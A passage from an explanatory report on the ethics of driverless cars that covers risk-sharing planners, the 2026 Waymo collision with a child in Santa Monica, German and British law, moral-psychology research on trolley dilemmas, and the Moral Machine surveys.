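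They built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the collision risk estimated from the car's own position, the altruistic one minimises the risk estimated from the positions of other road users, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. To estimate the risk from another driver's position, the planner needs a figure for how uncertain that driver is about what the car will do next. No good models of this exist yet, so the researchers tried low, moderate and high uncertainty. They used 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 based on recordings from an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others.

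Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own calculated risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall results because it exposed the car to considerable extra risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did. In one T-junction scenario, the car turned left in front of another vehicle under the egoistic setting but waited under the other two. The collective setting slowed the car very little. In the T-junction scenarios, the car covered an average of between 51.7 and 52.0 metres under that setting, compared with 52.3 metres under the egoistic one.

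These percentages measure a quantity that the planner was built to minimise, so we would expect some improvement. They don't count injuries. As in Geisslinger's test, the other vehicles didn't react to the car, so a driver it startled could not brake or swerve.

Tolksdorf and colleagues describe the planner in human terms. With the collective setting, the car merges more boldly when others can predict its movements and holds back when they can't, and the researchers call this "a form of self-reflection". They also compare the way it accepts extra risk to benefit others with the way human drivers behave. In the simulations, however, the self-reflection came from multiplying the spread of a probability distribution by a number the researchers had chosen. A considerate driver and this planner may both let the other car go first, but the driver might do it because she can imagine being cut off,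 and nothing in the planner corresponds to that.

### Do swerve dilemmas ever happen?

Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of emerging technology, thinks the swerve dilemma misdescribes the choices a driverless car makes. In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), she expected most driverless cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting step by step with incomplete information. At each step, the system assigns probabilities to the situations it might be in and picks the action with the best expected results over the steps to come. It then observes what happens and updates its probabilities. Like Nyholm and Smids, Roff objects that trolley cases leave out this uncertainty, and she thinks a car on a real road will rarely face a choice between two certain wrongs.

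Roff's other main argument is about training. A system that learns by trial and error might need to practise swerve dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times, and someone would have to score each choice as good or bad. The engineers would therefore need to know the right answer before they started, but philosophers haven't agreed on one. Asking the public would show what people think, which may not be what morality requires. Roff also finds something "morally repugnant" in treating a dilemma about human lives as a task for a machine to optimise.

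The argument from rarity is weaker than it looks, because a fleet that makes enough trips will meet some very rare events. Even if no car ever had to choose between two people in an emergency, its planner would still affect who gets hurt. This is known as the statistical trolley problem. Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey in *Science*, made the point in a 2019 article that compares driverless cars with bull bars, the metal bars fitted to the front of some vehicles. A bull bar gives the vehicle some protection and makes collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. Nobody can predict which pedestrian will die because of one, but across all the vehicles that have them, bull bars shift harm from some people to others.

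Lane position can have the same effect. On the invented figures in the table, a single pass will almost certainly hurt nobody, whether the car keeps close to the cyclist or near the centre line. But if a fleet makes 100 million passes a year, keeping close will seriously injure six cyclists and two people in cars, while keeping near the centre line will seriously injure two cyclists and eight people in cars. Anyone who sets the planner's weights is choosing between those two outcomes, even though no single pass is a dilemma.

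Roff could accept all of this. She wants people to scrutinise the objectives that engineers give these systems, such as the weights in a cost function. The remaining disagreement is about how much verdicts on trolley cases can help to set those weights. A trolley follows a set course unless someone intervenes, so people can ask whether diverting it is worse than letting it run on. A moving car has to be somewhere in its lane, and no position counts as leaving things alone. The risks are also tiny, which can change the verdict, as Nyholm and Smids argued, and the same person may be a cyclist one day and a passenger the next. So copying people's trolley verdicts would not settle where in the lane a car should drive.

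### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the crash, and much of what follows comes from its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

At about 8:30 in the morning, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north with nobody inside. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and ran into the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.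 A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to pull over, and it stayed there until the police arrived.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Using a model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, that impact would have had more than five times as much energy. The Robot Report, a trade news site, pointed out that outsiders could hardly check the 14 mph figure because Waymo had not released a video.

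The attentive driver in this comparison is a human reference driver, a model of how a person would have reacted. Waymo doesn't name the model in its statement, but in 2022 its researchers published one called NIEON, for a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes always on the conflict". It assumes that drivers react when what they see stops matching what they expected, and that they react sooner if the evidence builds up quickly. The researchers fitted the model to recordings of real drivers in crashes and near misses. For a new case, an analyst marks when the surprising event began and when it became obvious. The model then gives a reaction time, and a simulation calculates how fast the car would have been going at impact if a person had braked after that delay. NIEON is a tougher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

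Waymo's claim was about a human driver "in this same situation", which presumably means one already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. If so, the comparison covers how quickly a driver reacts, but not whether a careful person would have been going more slowly.

The vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took up this question five days after the crash, when it opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the case, mentions the nearby school, the drop-off hour, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It lists the SUV as one of those vehicles, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue. NHTSA planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the speed limit there, and what the car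 did after the impact. It later sent Waymo more detailed questions, which the company reproduced in its reply, including how it maps school zones, how often its cars drive through them, and how the cars detect children and groups of children.

The car was under the limit when it hit the girl. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The difference between 17 and 15 mph sounds trivial, yet it may have decided whether the car hit her. If the car braked evenly from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached her, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at anything up to about 15.9 mph:

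√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9

This calculation is rough, because brakes take a moment to reach full force and the girl was moving too. But it shows why a regulator would care about the seconds before she appeared. When she ran out, there was no dilemma, since braking hard was obviously right and the car did it faster than a person could. If anyone made a moral mistake, it was probably in choosing the car's speed on a street full of children.

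The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary. The agency is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not yet determined the probable cause. This was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 of the company's vehicles over school-bus safety violations.

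The collision is mixed evidence on whether a dependable AI must reason like a human brain. By Waymo's figures, the car did better than an attentive person because it reacted sooner than a human nervous system allows, so a closer copy of the human process would have hit the girl harder. But a good driver who sees a crossing guard and a line of parents' cars may well slow down before anything happens, because she knows how children behave at that time of day. A driverless car needs some equivalent of that knowledge. Its engineers could set a lower speed limit on the map or add a prediction step that allows for children hidden behind parked cars, and neither would require the car to think about children as a parent does.

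### What German and British law require

Germany was early to write rules for the swerve dilemma. In 2017 a government-appointed ethics commission published 20 principles for automated driving. As Chen and colleagues summarise them, the principles put human life above property and rule out accident algorithms based on personal attributes. The commission's examples were age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also refused to let programmers offset one victim against another, though it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The commission doubted that anyone could write an ethically unquestionable standard in advance for a true choice between one life and another.

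In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to require cars that drive themselves without a human driver to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid damaging one thing or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The car in Lin's case therefore cannot legally use age to choose between the eight-year-old girl and the 80-year-old grandmother.

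The law restricts how the software values people when it can't avoid endangering someone, but the software can still distinguish children from adults when predicting what they will do. Children run into the road more often, and a planner that predicts this will slow down near them. It uses age to estimate what might happen, without counting a child's life as worth more than an adult's. A car that ignored age would be more dangerous to the girl in Santa Monica.

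Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets a general standard of safety. It requires the government to set out the detail in a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The phrase echoes the existing law for human drivers, under which someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

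Being "careful and competent" takes more than quick reactions. The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison is competent in an emergency, but we can't judge whether that driver is also careful without knowing how fast they would have driven outside the school. Anyone applying the British standard to the Santa Monica case would have to ask the same question NHTSA did.

Neither Britain nor Germany requires a car to have feelings or a brain-like design, or to follow the steps of human thought. The British standard compares a car's safety with that of a careful human driver, so a car could meet it by a completely different process. Of the four kinds of likeness, *same verdicts* is the closest match to the two countries' rules, but only a loose one. The British standard lets a car be safer than that driver, and so brake where the driver would have carried on. German law also forbids some verdicts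 that many people would give. A car may not spare the child because she is younger, even if most of the public would want it to.

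## How do people judge and act in swerve dilemmas, and how reliably?

To make a driverless car handle swerve dilemmas as people do, an engineer would first need to know how people decide. Psychologists have studied this since about 2000, mostly by asking people about trolley dilemmas and more recently by having them drive in simulations. They know a good deal about the judgments people make but still disagree about the mental steps behind them.

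### Two processes in conflict

Most people would throw Thomson's switch but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) proposes that emotion explains the difference, because the thought of pushing someone to his death is more upsetting than the thought of throwing a switch with the same result.

To test this, the team used 60 short dilemmas. Some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" cases, such as the footbridge or taking one person's organs to save five others, and "impersonal" cases, such as the switch or keeping the money from a lost wallet. In each of two experiments, nine people judged all 60 dilemmas while in a brain scanner.

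The personal cases produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind while a person reasons. In the second experiment, where the team recorded reaction times, people took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than to call it inappropriate. The other two types of dilemma showed no such difference. Greene compared this with the trouble people have in naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because they can't help reading the word. Someone who approves of the push likewise has to get past an emotional reaction.

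Dual-process theory grew out of these results. It holds that people feel a fast, emotional aversion to acts such as pushing, and add up the lives through a slower, deliberate process. At the switch the aversion is weak, so most people make the harm-minimising choice, which psychologists usually call "utilitarian". On the footbridge the aversion usually outweighs the number of lives saved. A second scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), supported the theory's account of the deliberate process. Brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control became active when people worked through difficult personal dilemmas.

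A scan can show that a brain area is active during a judgement, but not that the judgement depends on it. Brain damage provides a stronger test. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that people need for normal social emotions. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with none. The patients answered impersonal dilemmas like both comparison groups, but they approved of killing more often than either group in personal dilemmas with a real conflict, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group in hiding.

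The patients still rejected killings that had only a selfish motive, so the damage had not made them indifferent to murder. It seems to have weakened whatever makes most people balk at a terrible act that saves lives. Caltech's *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows* describes the result more positively, with the patients quickly able to "do the arithmetic". There were only six patients, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten papers with similar results, some on people with other frontal injuries or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

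### Doubts about the theory

Much of this evidence comes from one flawed set of dilemmas. According to *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, all the personal cases in the set appear to involve physical harm, but only half of the impersonal ones do. The brain scans may therefore have recorded people's response to the thought of bodily injury, whether or not it influenced their verdicts. In the same paper, participants reported their emotions as they judged dilemmas. These emotions were strong but correlated only weakly with the verdicts.

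*A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research* (McGuire et al., 2009) traced the reaction-time result to a few personal dilemmas that almost everyone quickly rejected. These rejections had lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers, and the difference disappeared when those dilemmas were excluded. Greene accepted the criticism but thought later experiments still supported the theory. In one of them, doing a distracting mental task while judging personal dilemmas slowed only people's harm-minimising answers.

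Inferring an emotion from an active brain area is also risky, because most areas have several functions. Tassy and colleagues (2012) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the region that the 2004 study had linked to reasoning and control. On a simple reading of the theory, people should have made fewer harm-minimising choices, but they made more. Most of the scanning studies are also small. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* lists samples including 13, 16, 19 and 28 people, though one study had 73.

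The patients' behaviour also complicates the theory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reject low offers more often than other people do, according to *The role of social cognition in decision making*. If the damage simply dulled emotion, they should accept such offers more readily, since a little money is better than none. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they also judge acts mostly by results and neglect intentions, which gives them unusual views of accidents and failed attempts at harm. The review suggests that they have trouble considering anything not in front of them, including other people's intentions and the future effects of their own actions.

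McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal. The arousal fits Greene's theory. But damage to a memory region can also change a moral verdict, so the verdict depends on more than competition between emotion and calculation.

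The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that the standard dilemmas confuse what a verdict is with how intuitive it is. In the footbridge case, the harm-minimising answer is counterintuitive. *The Neural Basis of Intuitive and Counterintuitive Moral Judgment* (Kahane et al., 2012) added cases in which that answer is intuitive, such as telling a lie to prevent serious harm. The differences in brain activity depended more on whether an answer was intuitive than on whether it minimised harm. In a 2015 paper, Kahane's group also found that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several are not especially concerned about the general good in other ways, such as helping distant strangers. Some may just be less troubled by killing. Calling their answers "utilitarian" is therefore misleading, and a machine trained on them would not necessarily learn to give everyone's interests equal weight.

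Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, asked people to answer under time pressure and then let them reconsider. Most of those who ended up with the harm-minimising answer had given it straight away, so it can evidently be a gut reaction too.

People reliably judge the footbridge sacrifice more harshly than the switch sacrifice. In a 2022 replication by Bago and a large international team, with 27,502 people in 45 countries, participants in every cultural region judged a sacrifice more harshly when it took physical force. Psychologists broadly agree that emotion contributes to the aversion to harming someone with one's own hands. They disagree about whether moral judgement consists of exactly two processes, and whether the fast one follows rules while the slow one counts lives.

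### Other explanations of the same verdicts

Fiery Cushman, one of Koenigs's co-authors, keeps two processes but divides them differently. In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), he argues that both involve thought as well as feeling, and he takes the distinction between them from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. One process is close to habit and stores a value for each type of action, based on how that action turned out before. The other uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to, and then values the outcome. Most people learned as children that pushing someone turns out badly, so the habit-like process gives pushing a low value. Few people have ever used a railway switch, so that process has no stored value for using one.

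This account predicts that an action can feel wrong even when it obviously does no harm. Cushman and colleagues tested this by having people act out violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. The participants' blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do it, although they knew nobody would get hurt. Molly Crockett's *Models of Morality* (2013) proposes a similar scheme but adds a third component, a reflex that makes people hold back when they expect something bad.

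A virtual reality experiment at first seemed to favour Cushman's theory over Greene's. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers in this field, including one in which Francis and colleagues divided 40 people between a written footbridge dilemma and a virtual one. Of those who read the dilemma, 20% thought it acceptable to push the man and 10% said they would do it. In the headset, 70% pushed him. Heart rates also rose more in the headset, so on Greene's theory there should have been less pushing. Cushman's theory can explain the result if seeing five people on the track draws attention to the outcome.

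A later team tested that explanation by making the consequences of inaction more vivid, but the share of people who pushed did not change significantly. Replacing the push with a gesture also made little difference (53% pushed and 55% gestured). If people had a habit-like aversion to pushing, the gesture should have been easier. So nobody has a good explanation of why people who condemn the push in written dilemmas carry it out in virtual reality, though perhaps some of them treat it as a game.

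John Mikhail explains moral judgements by analogy with grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to state the rule it breaks. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), Mikhail suggests that people similarly analyse an action without noticing, before any emotion arises, working out who caused what, what was intended, and which harms were means and which were side effects. They then apply unconscious rules, including a ban on intentional battery and something like the doctrine of double effect that Foot discussed.

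Two variants of the switch case support him. In both, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five unless something on the loop stopped it. In the first, a heavy man's body stops it. In the second, a heavy object stops it, and a man is standing in front of the object. The physical action is the same and one man dies either way, but he is a means in the first case, while his death is a side effect in the second. Hauser and colleagues (2007) put these cases to several thousand people online, and 56% approved of the first and 72% of the second. Most people could not adequately explain why they treated cases like these differently. The gap is real but much smaller than the one between the switch and the footbridge, so the distinction between means and side effects is probably only part of the explanation.

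Sydney Levine and colleagues think that people also judge by what everyone could agree to. This is a psychological version of contractualism, the view that right actions follow rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), they described a lake where anglers can buy a powerful new hook. A few people can use it safely, but if many do, the fish will die out. Participants judged an angler who used the hook more harshly when many others wanted one than when few did, though his own catch did the same damage in both cases. Participants seemed to ask what would happen if everybody who wanted to use the hook felt free to.

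Levine's group later fitted this into a larger theory, in *Resource-Rational Contractualism*. Working out what everybody would agree to takes a lot of thought, so people usually take a shortcut, such as following a familiar rule or comparing outcomes. They reason about agreement when the rule fits badly and the stakes justify the effort. On this view, the processes that Greene and Cushman describe are shortcuts for estimating what everybody would agree to. The theory covers more of everyday morality than the others do but is harder to test, since almost any verdict could result from one shortcut or another.

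### At the wheel

If adding up lives takes slow deliberation, people in a hurry should do less of it. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Suter and Hertwig gave some people eight seconds to answer and made others think for three minutes. The hurried group made fewer harm-minimising choices in cases like the footbridge. Other experiments have found no effect of time pressure. A driver at the bend would have far less time than even the hurried group had.

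Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people, many of them students or visitors to a philosophy conference, drive a virtual car. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and the driver chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Drivers had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

When drivers had four seconds to choose, a formula that gave each obstacle a single value predicted about 92% of their choices. A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which meant a 65.5% chance that a driver would spare the boy over the man. When drivers had one second, the formula predicted only 81% of their choices. Some trials left one lane empty to measure how often drivers made mistakes. Drivers still hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds, and in 12.0% when they had one. This rise of about nine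 percentage points is nearly as large as the formula's loss of accuracy, so the time pressure may have caused more mistakes without much changing how drivers valued each obstacle.

In a follow-up, *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) presented similar choices either as text or as a simulated drive along a realistic street, to 85 people in one study and 93 in another. The format made little difference. Participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The preference for the young weakened when participants had only 1.2 or 1.6 seconds, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people had misidentified the figures or had run out of time to weigh them.

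Drivers with a steering wheel did much worse than the people in these experiments, who pressed keys. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, used a full-size car surrounded by screens. Sixteen people drove round a foggy curve at 45 mph (72 km/h) and, two seconds before impact, saw five pedestrians ahead and one to the left. It was too late to brake. Only 43% steered left and hit one person instead of five. Afterwards, drivers who had hit five people agreed about as strongly as those who had hit one that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible in a crash.

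Another 16 drivers faced the same five pedestrians with nobody on the left. Only ten (62.5%) avoided the group, and the other six drove into it. These six can't have been following a moral principle against swerving. They probably reacted too late, and the experimenters had also told everyone to stay in the right-hand lane. If so many drivers fail when the answer is obvious, the 43% in the first group is weak evidence of what drivers value.

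Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, compared what drivers did in a simulated crash with what they later thought right. A lorry pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's lane, and the brakes failed. Drivers could swerve left into the bus, swerve right into barriers or hit the lorry. Seven of the 16 spared the bus. After watching a video of the crash, 11 chose a response that would have spared the bus as the most ethical. Only half of the drivers had done what they later chose. With so few people, the difference between seven and 11 could be due to chance. Perhaps more telling, none of the drivers described the crash as having forced an ethical choice on them.

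Pradhan's drivers met only one layout, so a habit of swerving in one direction could have looked like a moral choice. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, therefore reversed the vehicles in half their trials, so that sometimes the lorry pulled out and sometimes the bus did. Thirty-one students met each layout three times. The two vehicles came into view four, five or seven seconds ahead, but the one behind always pulled out with two seconds to go. The table gives the share of drivers who spared the bus.

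| Vehicles in view for | Lorry pulls out | Bus pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

The drivers were about twice as likely to swerve right as left, which is a sensible habit in a country that drives on the right. When the lorry pulled out, swerving right or going straight spared the bus, but when the bus pulled out, going straight meant hitting it. Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers make more harm-minimising choices when they have more time to take in the scene, but the right-hand column doesn't support that, since the figure rises and then falls by half. The drivers also all faced the six scenes in the same order, so practice may have affected the results.

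People can make such choices quickly when the controls are easy. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of an automated car and could move it to another lane. They mostly avoided a group of five pedestrians, even with only one to three seconds to act. People may respond differently when the choice would kill the driver. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reported that people in simulated dilemmas were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves for others. But in *To Brake or Not to Brake?*, where pedestrians blocked the road after a sharp curve and the whole event took about 1.8 seconds, only one participant steered off a cliff to avoid them. The others may have preferred to save themselves, or they may not have thought of the cliff as an option.

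People do roughly what they say is right when they have four seconds and a simple control, but many don't when they have two seconds and a steering wheel. Their response in that case looks more like a reflex than a different moral opinion.

### How steady are the verdicts?

Even verdicts given at leisure depend on the order of the questions. People who have just considered the footbridge case tend to judge the switch case more harshly than people who consider the switch case first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 324 professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), along with other academics and members of the public. Philosophers have studied these cases and often hold a settled view of them, but the order affected them at least as much as the others. It also affected whether they later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, a principle that many of them would have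 known since they were students.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same two researchers made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of each case, but this didn't make their judgments steadier. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issue, were no steadier either. The experiment also tested framing effects, in which a different description of the same facts changes people's choices. If 600 people have a fatal disease, a programme that "saves 200" sounds better than one under which "400 die", though the two are identical. The wording influenced philosophers about as much as it did other academics.

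The order in which people see the dilemmas also affects their answers in virtual reality. In an experiment with 40 people that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, those who read the dilemmas before facing them in a headset often switched to the harm-minimising choice, while those who started with the headset answered more consistently across the two formats. An estimate of how far people's actions depart from their principles would therefore depend on which format came first.

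The perspective people imagine may be the most important part of how a driverless-car dilemma is framed. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* asked people to consider a crash as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and the action they preferred depended strongly on that perspective. A survey that shows the street through the windscreen therefore influences people's answers by placing them inside the car.

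Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. In the classic example, Ritov and Baron (1990) found that many people would refuse a vaccine for a child if it could be fatal, even when the disease was more likely to kill the child. At the bend, this bias would lead people to favour staying on course.

In driving experiments, though, the bias is weak. Sütfeld's 2017 study found a small reluctance to change lanes when drivers had four seconds and none when they had one. The 2019 study found some bias in its first experiment, where it affected choices far less than the victims' age did, but its second experiment was inconclusive. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* compared a version in which the car would hit a pedestrian if it stayed on course with one in which it would hit the pedestrian if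 it swerved. In each version, about a quarter of people chose to sacrifice the pedestrian. The share changed most among people who took no one's side and had time to deliberate, falling from 38% to 29% when hitting the pedestrian required a swerve.

Sütfeld and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A driver may feel responsible for wherever the car goes, so holding the wheel straight doesn't feel like doing nothing.

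### Which human process?

"The human way of deciding" therefore covers several processes, which can lead to different choices in the same case. Suppose a driver faces the case from the start of this report, with three people in the lane and a man on the pavement. A habit-like aversion to mounting the kerb would keep her on course, and the three would die. A planning process that predicted and compared the deaths would lead her to swerve. Mikhail's unconscious rules would probably permit the swerve, because the man's death would be a side effect of avoiding the three, but they wouldn't require it. Reasoning about what all road users could agree to might support either choice, because people who didn't know where they would be standing might want fewer deaths, or might want pavements to stay safe whatever happens in the road. If the driver had only two seconds, the direction she steered might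 be arbitrary.

Anyone who demands that a machine use the same process as people has to say which process they mean. "Whatever happens in a driver's head" is not an adequate answer, because drivers in Samuel's simulator sometimes hit five people when the lane beside them was empty. Most people who make the demand presumably mean a more reflective process, and they need a reason for choosing that human process over another.

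The weaker demand for the *same verdicts* is also incomplete. Engineers who collected verdicts for a car to copy would have to decide how long people may think, whose perspective they should take and which case they see first. Each choice can change the verdicts, and so what the car learns to do.

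## What do people want the car to do, and should their answers decide it?

An engineer who wants a car to reach the same verdicts as people could start by asking them. The study that *Science* published in 2016 consisted of six surveys. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported results from between 182 and 451 Americans in each survey. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each was paid 25 cents.

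### Approving of a car and buying it

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. In that survey, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

In the third survey, people imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. But their median rating for how likely they would be to buy such a car was only 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different crash algorithms. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median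 of 50 points for how moral it was and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 as a choice for their own.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Governments often deal with such problems by law, such as by requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. But participants were reluctant to accept a law that made cars minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

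Bonnefon and colleagues feared that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. As a made-up example, suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, that driverless cars would prevent 900 of those deaths, and that a harm-minimising crash rule would save another five people a year. If the rule delayed the switch to driverless cars by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save that many.

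Participants were guessing about a product that nobody could buy in 2015, and the researchers warned that opinion might change. Waymo's passengers hail a car and never have to buy one. But the surveys do complicate the demand that a car reach the *same verdicts* as people, because people gave one answer when asked what the car should do and another when asked what they would buy. One could reply that only the first answer is a moral verdict, since plenty of people think it would be better to give more to charity and don't do it. Opposition to the law is harder to dismiss as selfishness, because someone might sincerely think that a government should not order a car to kill its owner. An engineer would then have to choose between people's view of what the car should do and their view of what anyone may require it to do.

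### Forty million decisions

In June 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and others opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge driverless-car dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

In each dilemma, a driverless car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The software fills each group with one to five members from a set of 20 characters that includes a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. The team deliberately left out the option of slowing the car down, so that nobody could avoid the hard choice.

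A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 test six features (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

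A single click doesn't reveal why someone made it. A visitor who spares two girls and sacrifices an old man might care about age, number or gender. The team used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that separates the influence of each feature by comparing choices across a large number of randomly varied options. For age, the measure was:

preference for the young = (probability of sparing young characters) − (probability of sparing elderly characters)

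The result was 0.49, which means that when one group was young and the other elderly, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more people over fewer. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak, so omission bias was slight, as it was in the driving simulators. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* applies the same measure to language models.

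An average like this doesn't show how people disagree. A score of 0.49 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest never do. In the second case, a car that followed the majority would go against the wishes of a quarter of the population every time.

The team also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. A clustering program grouped countries with similar scores on the nine features, and three large clusters emerged:

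- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some places with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for women over men. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally, and those from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

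The strength of a preference can matter even when every country shares it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, think a rule that makes law-abiding pedestrians safer at the expense of jaywalkers would probably be well received in the Netherlands and Singapore but might cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to reach the same verdicts as the public would have to decide which country's public to follow, and perhaps use different software in different countries.

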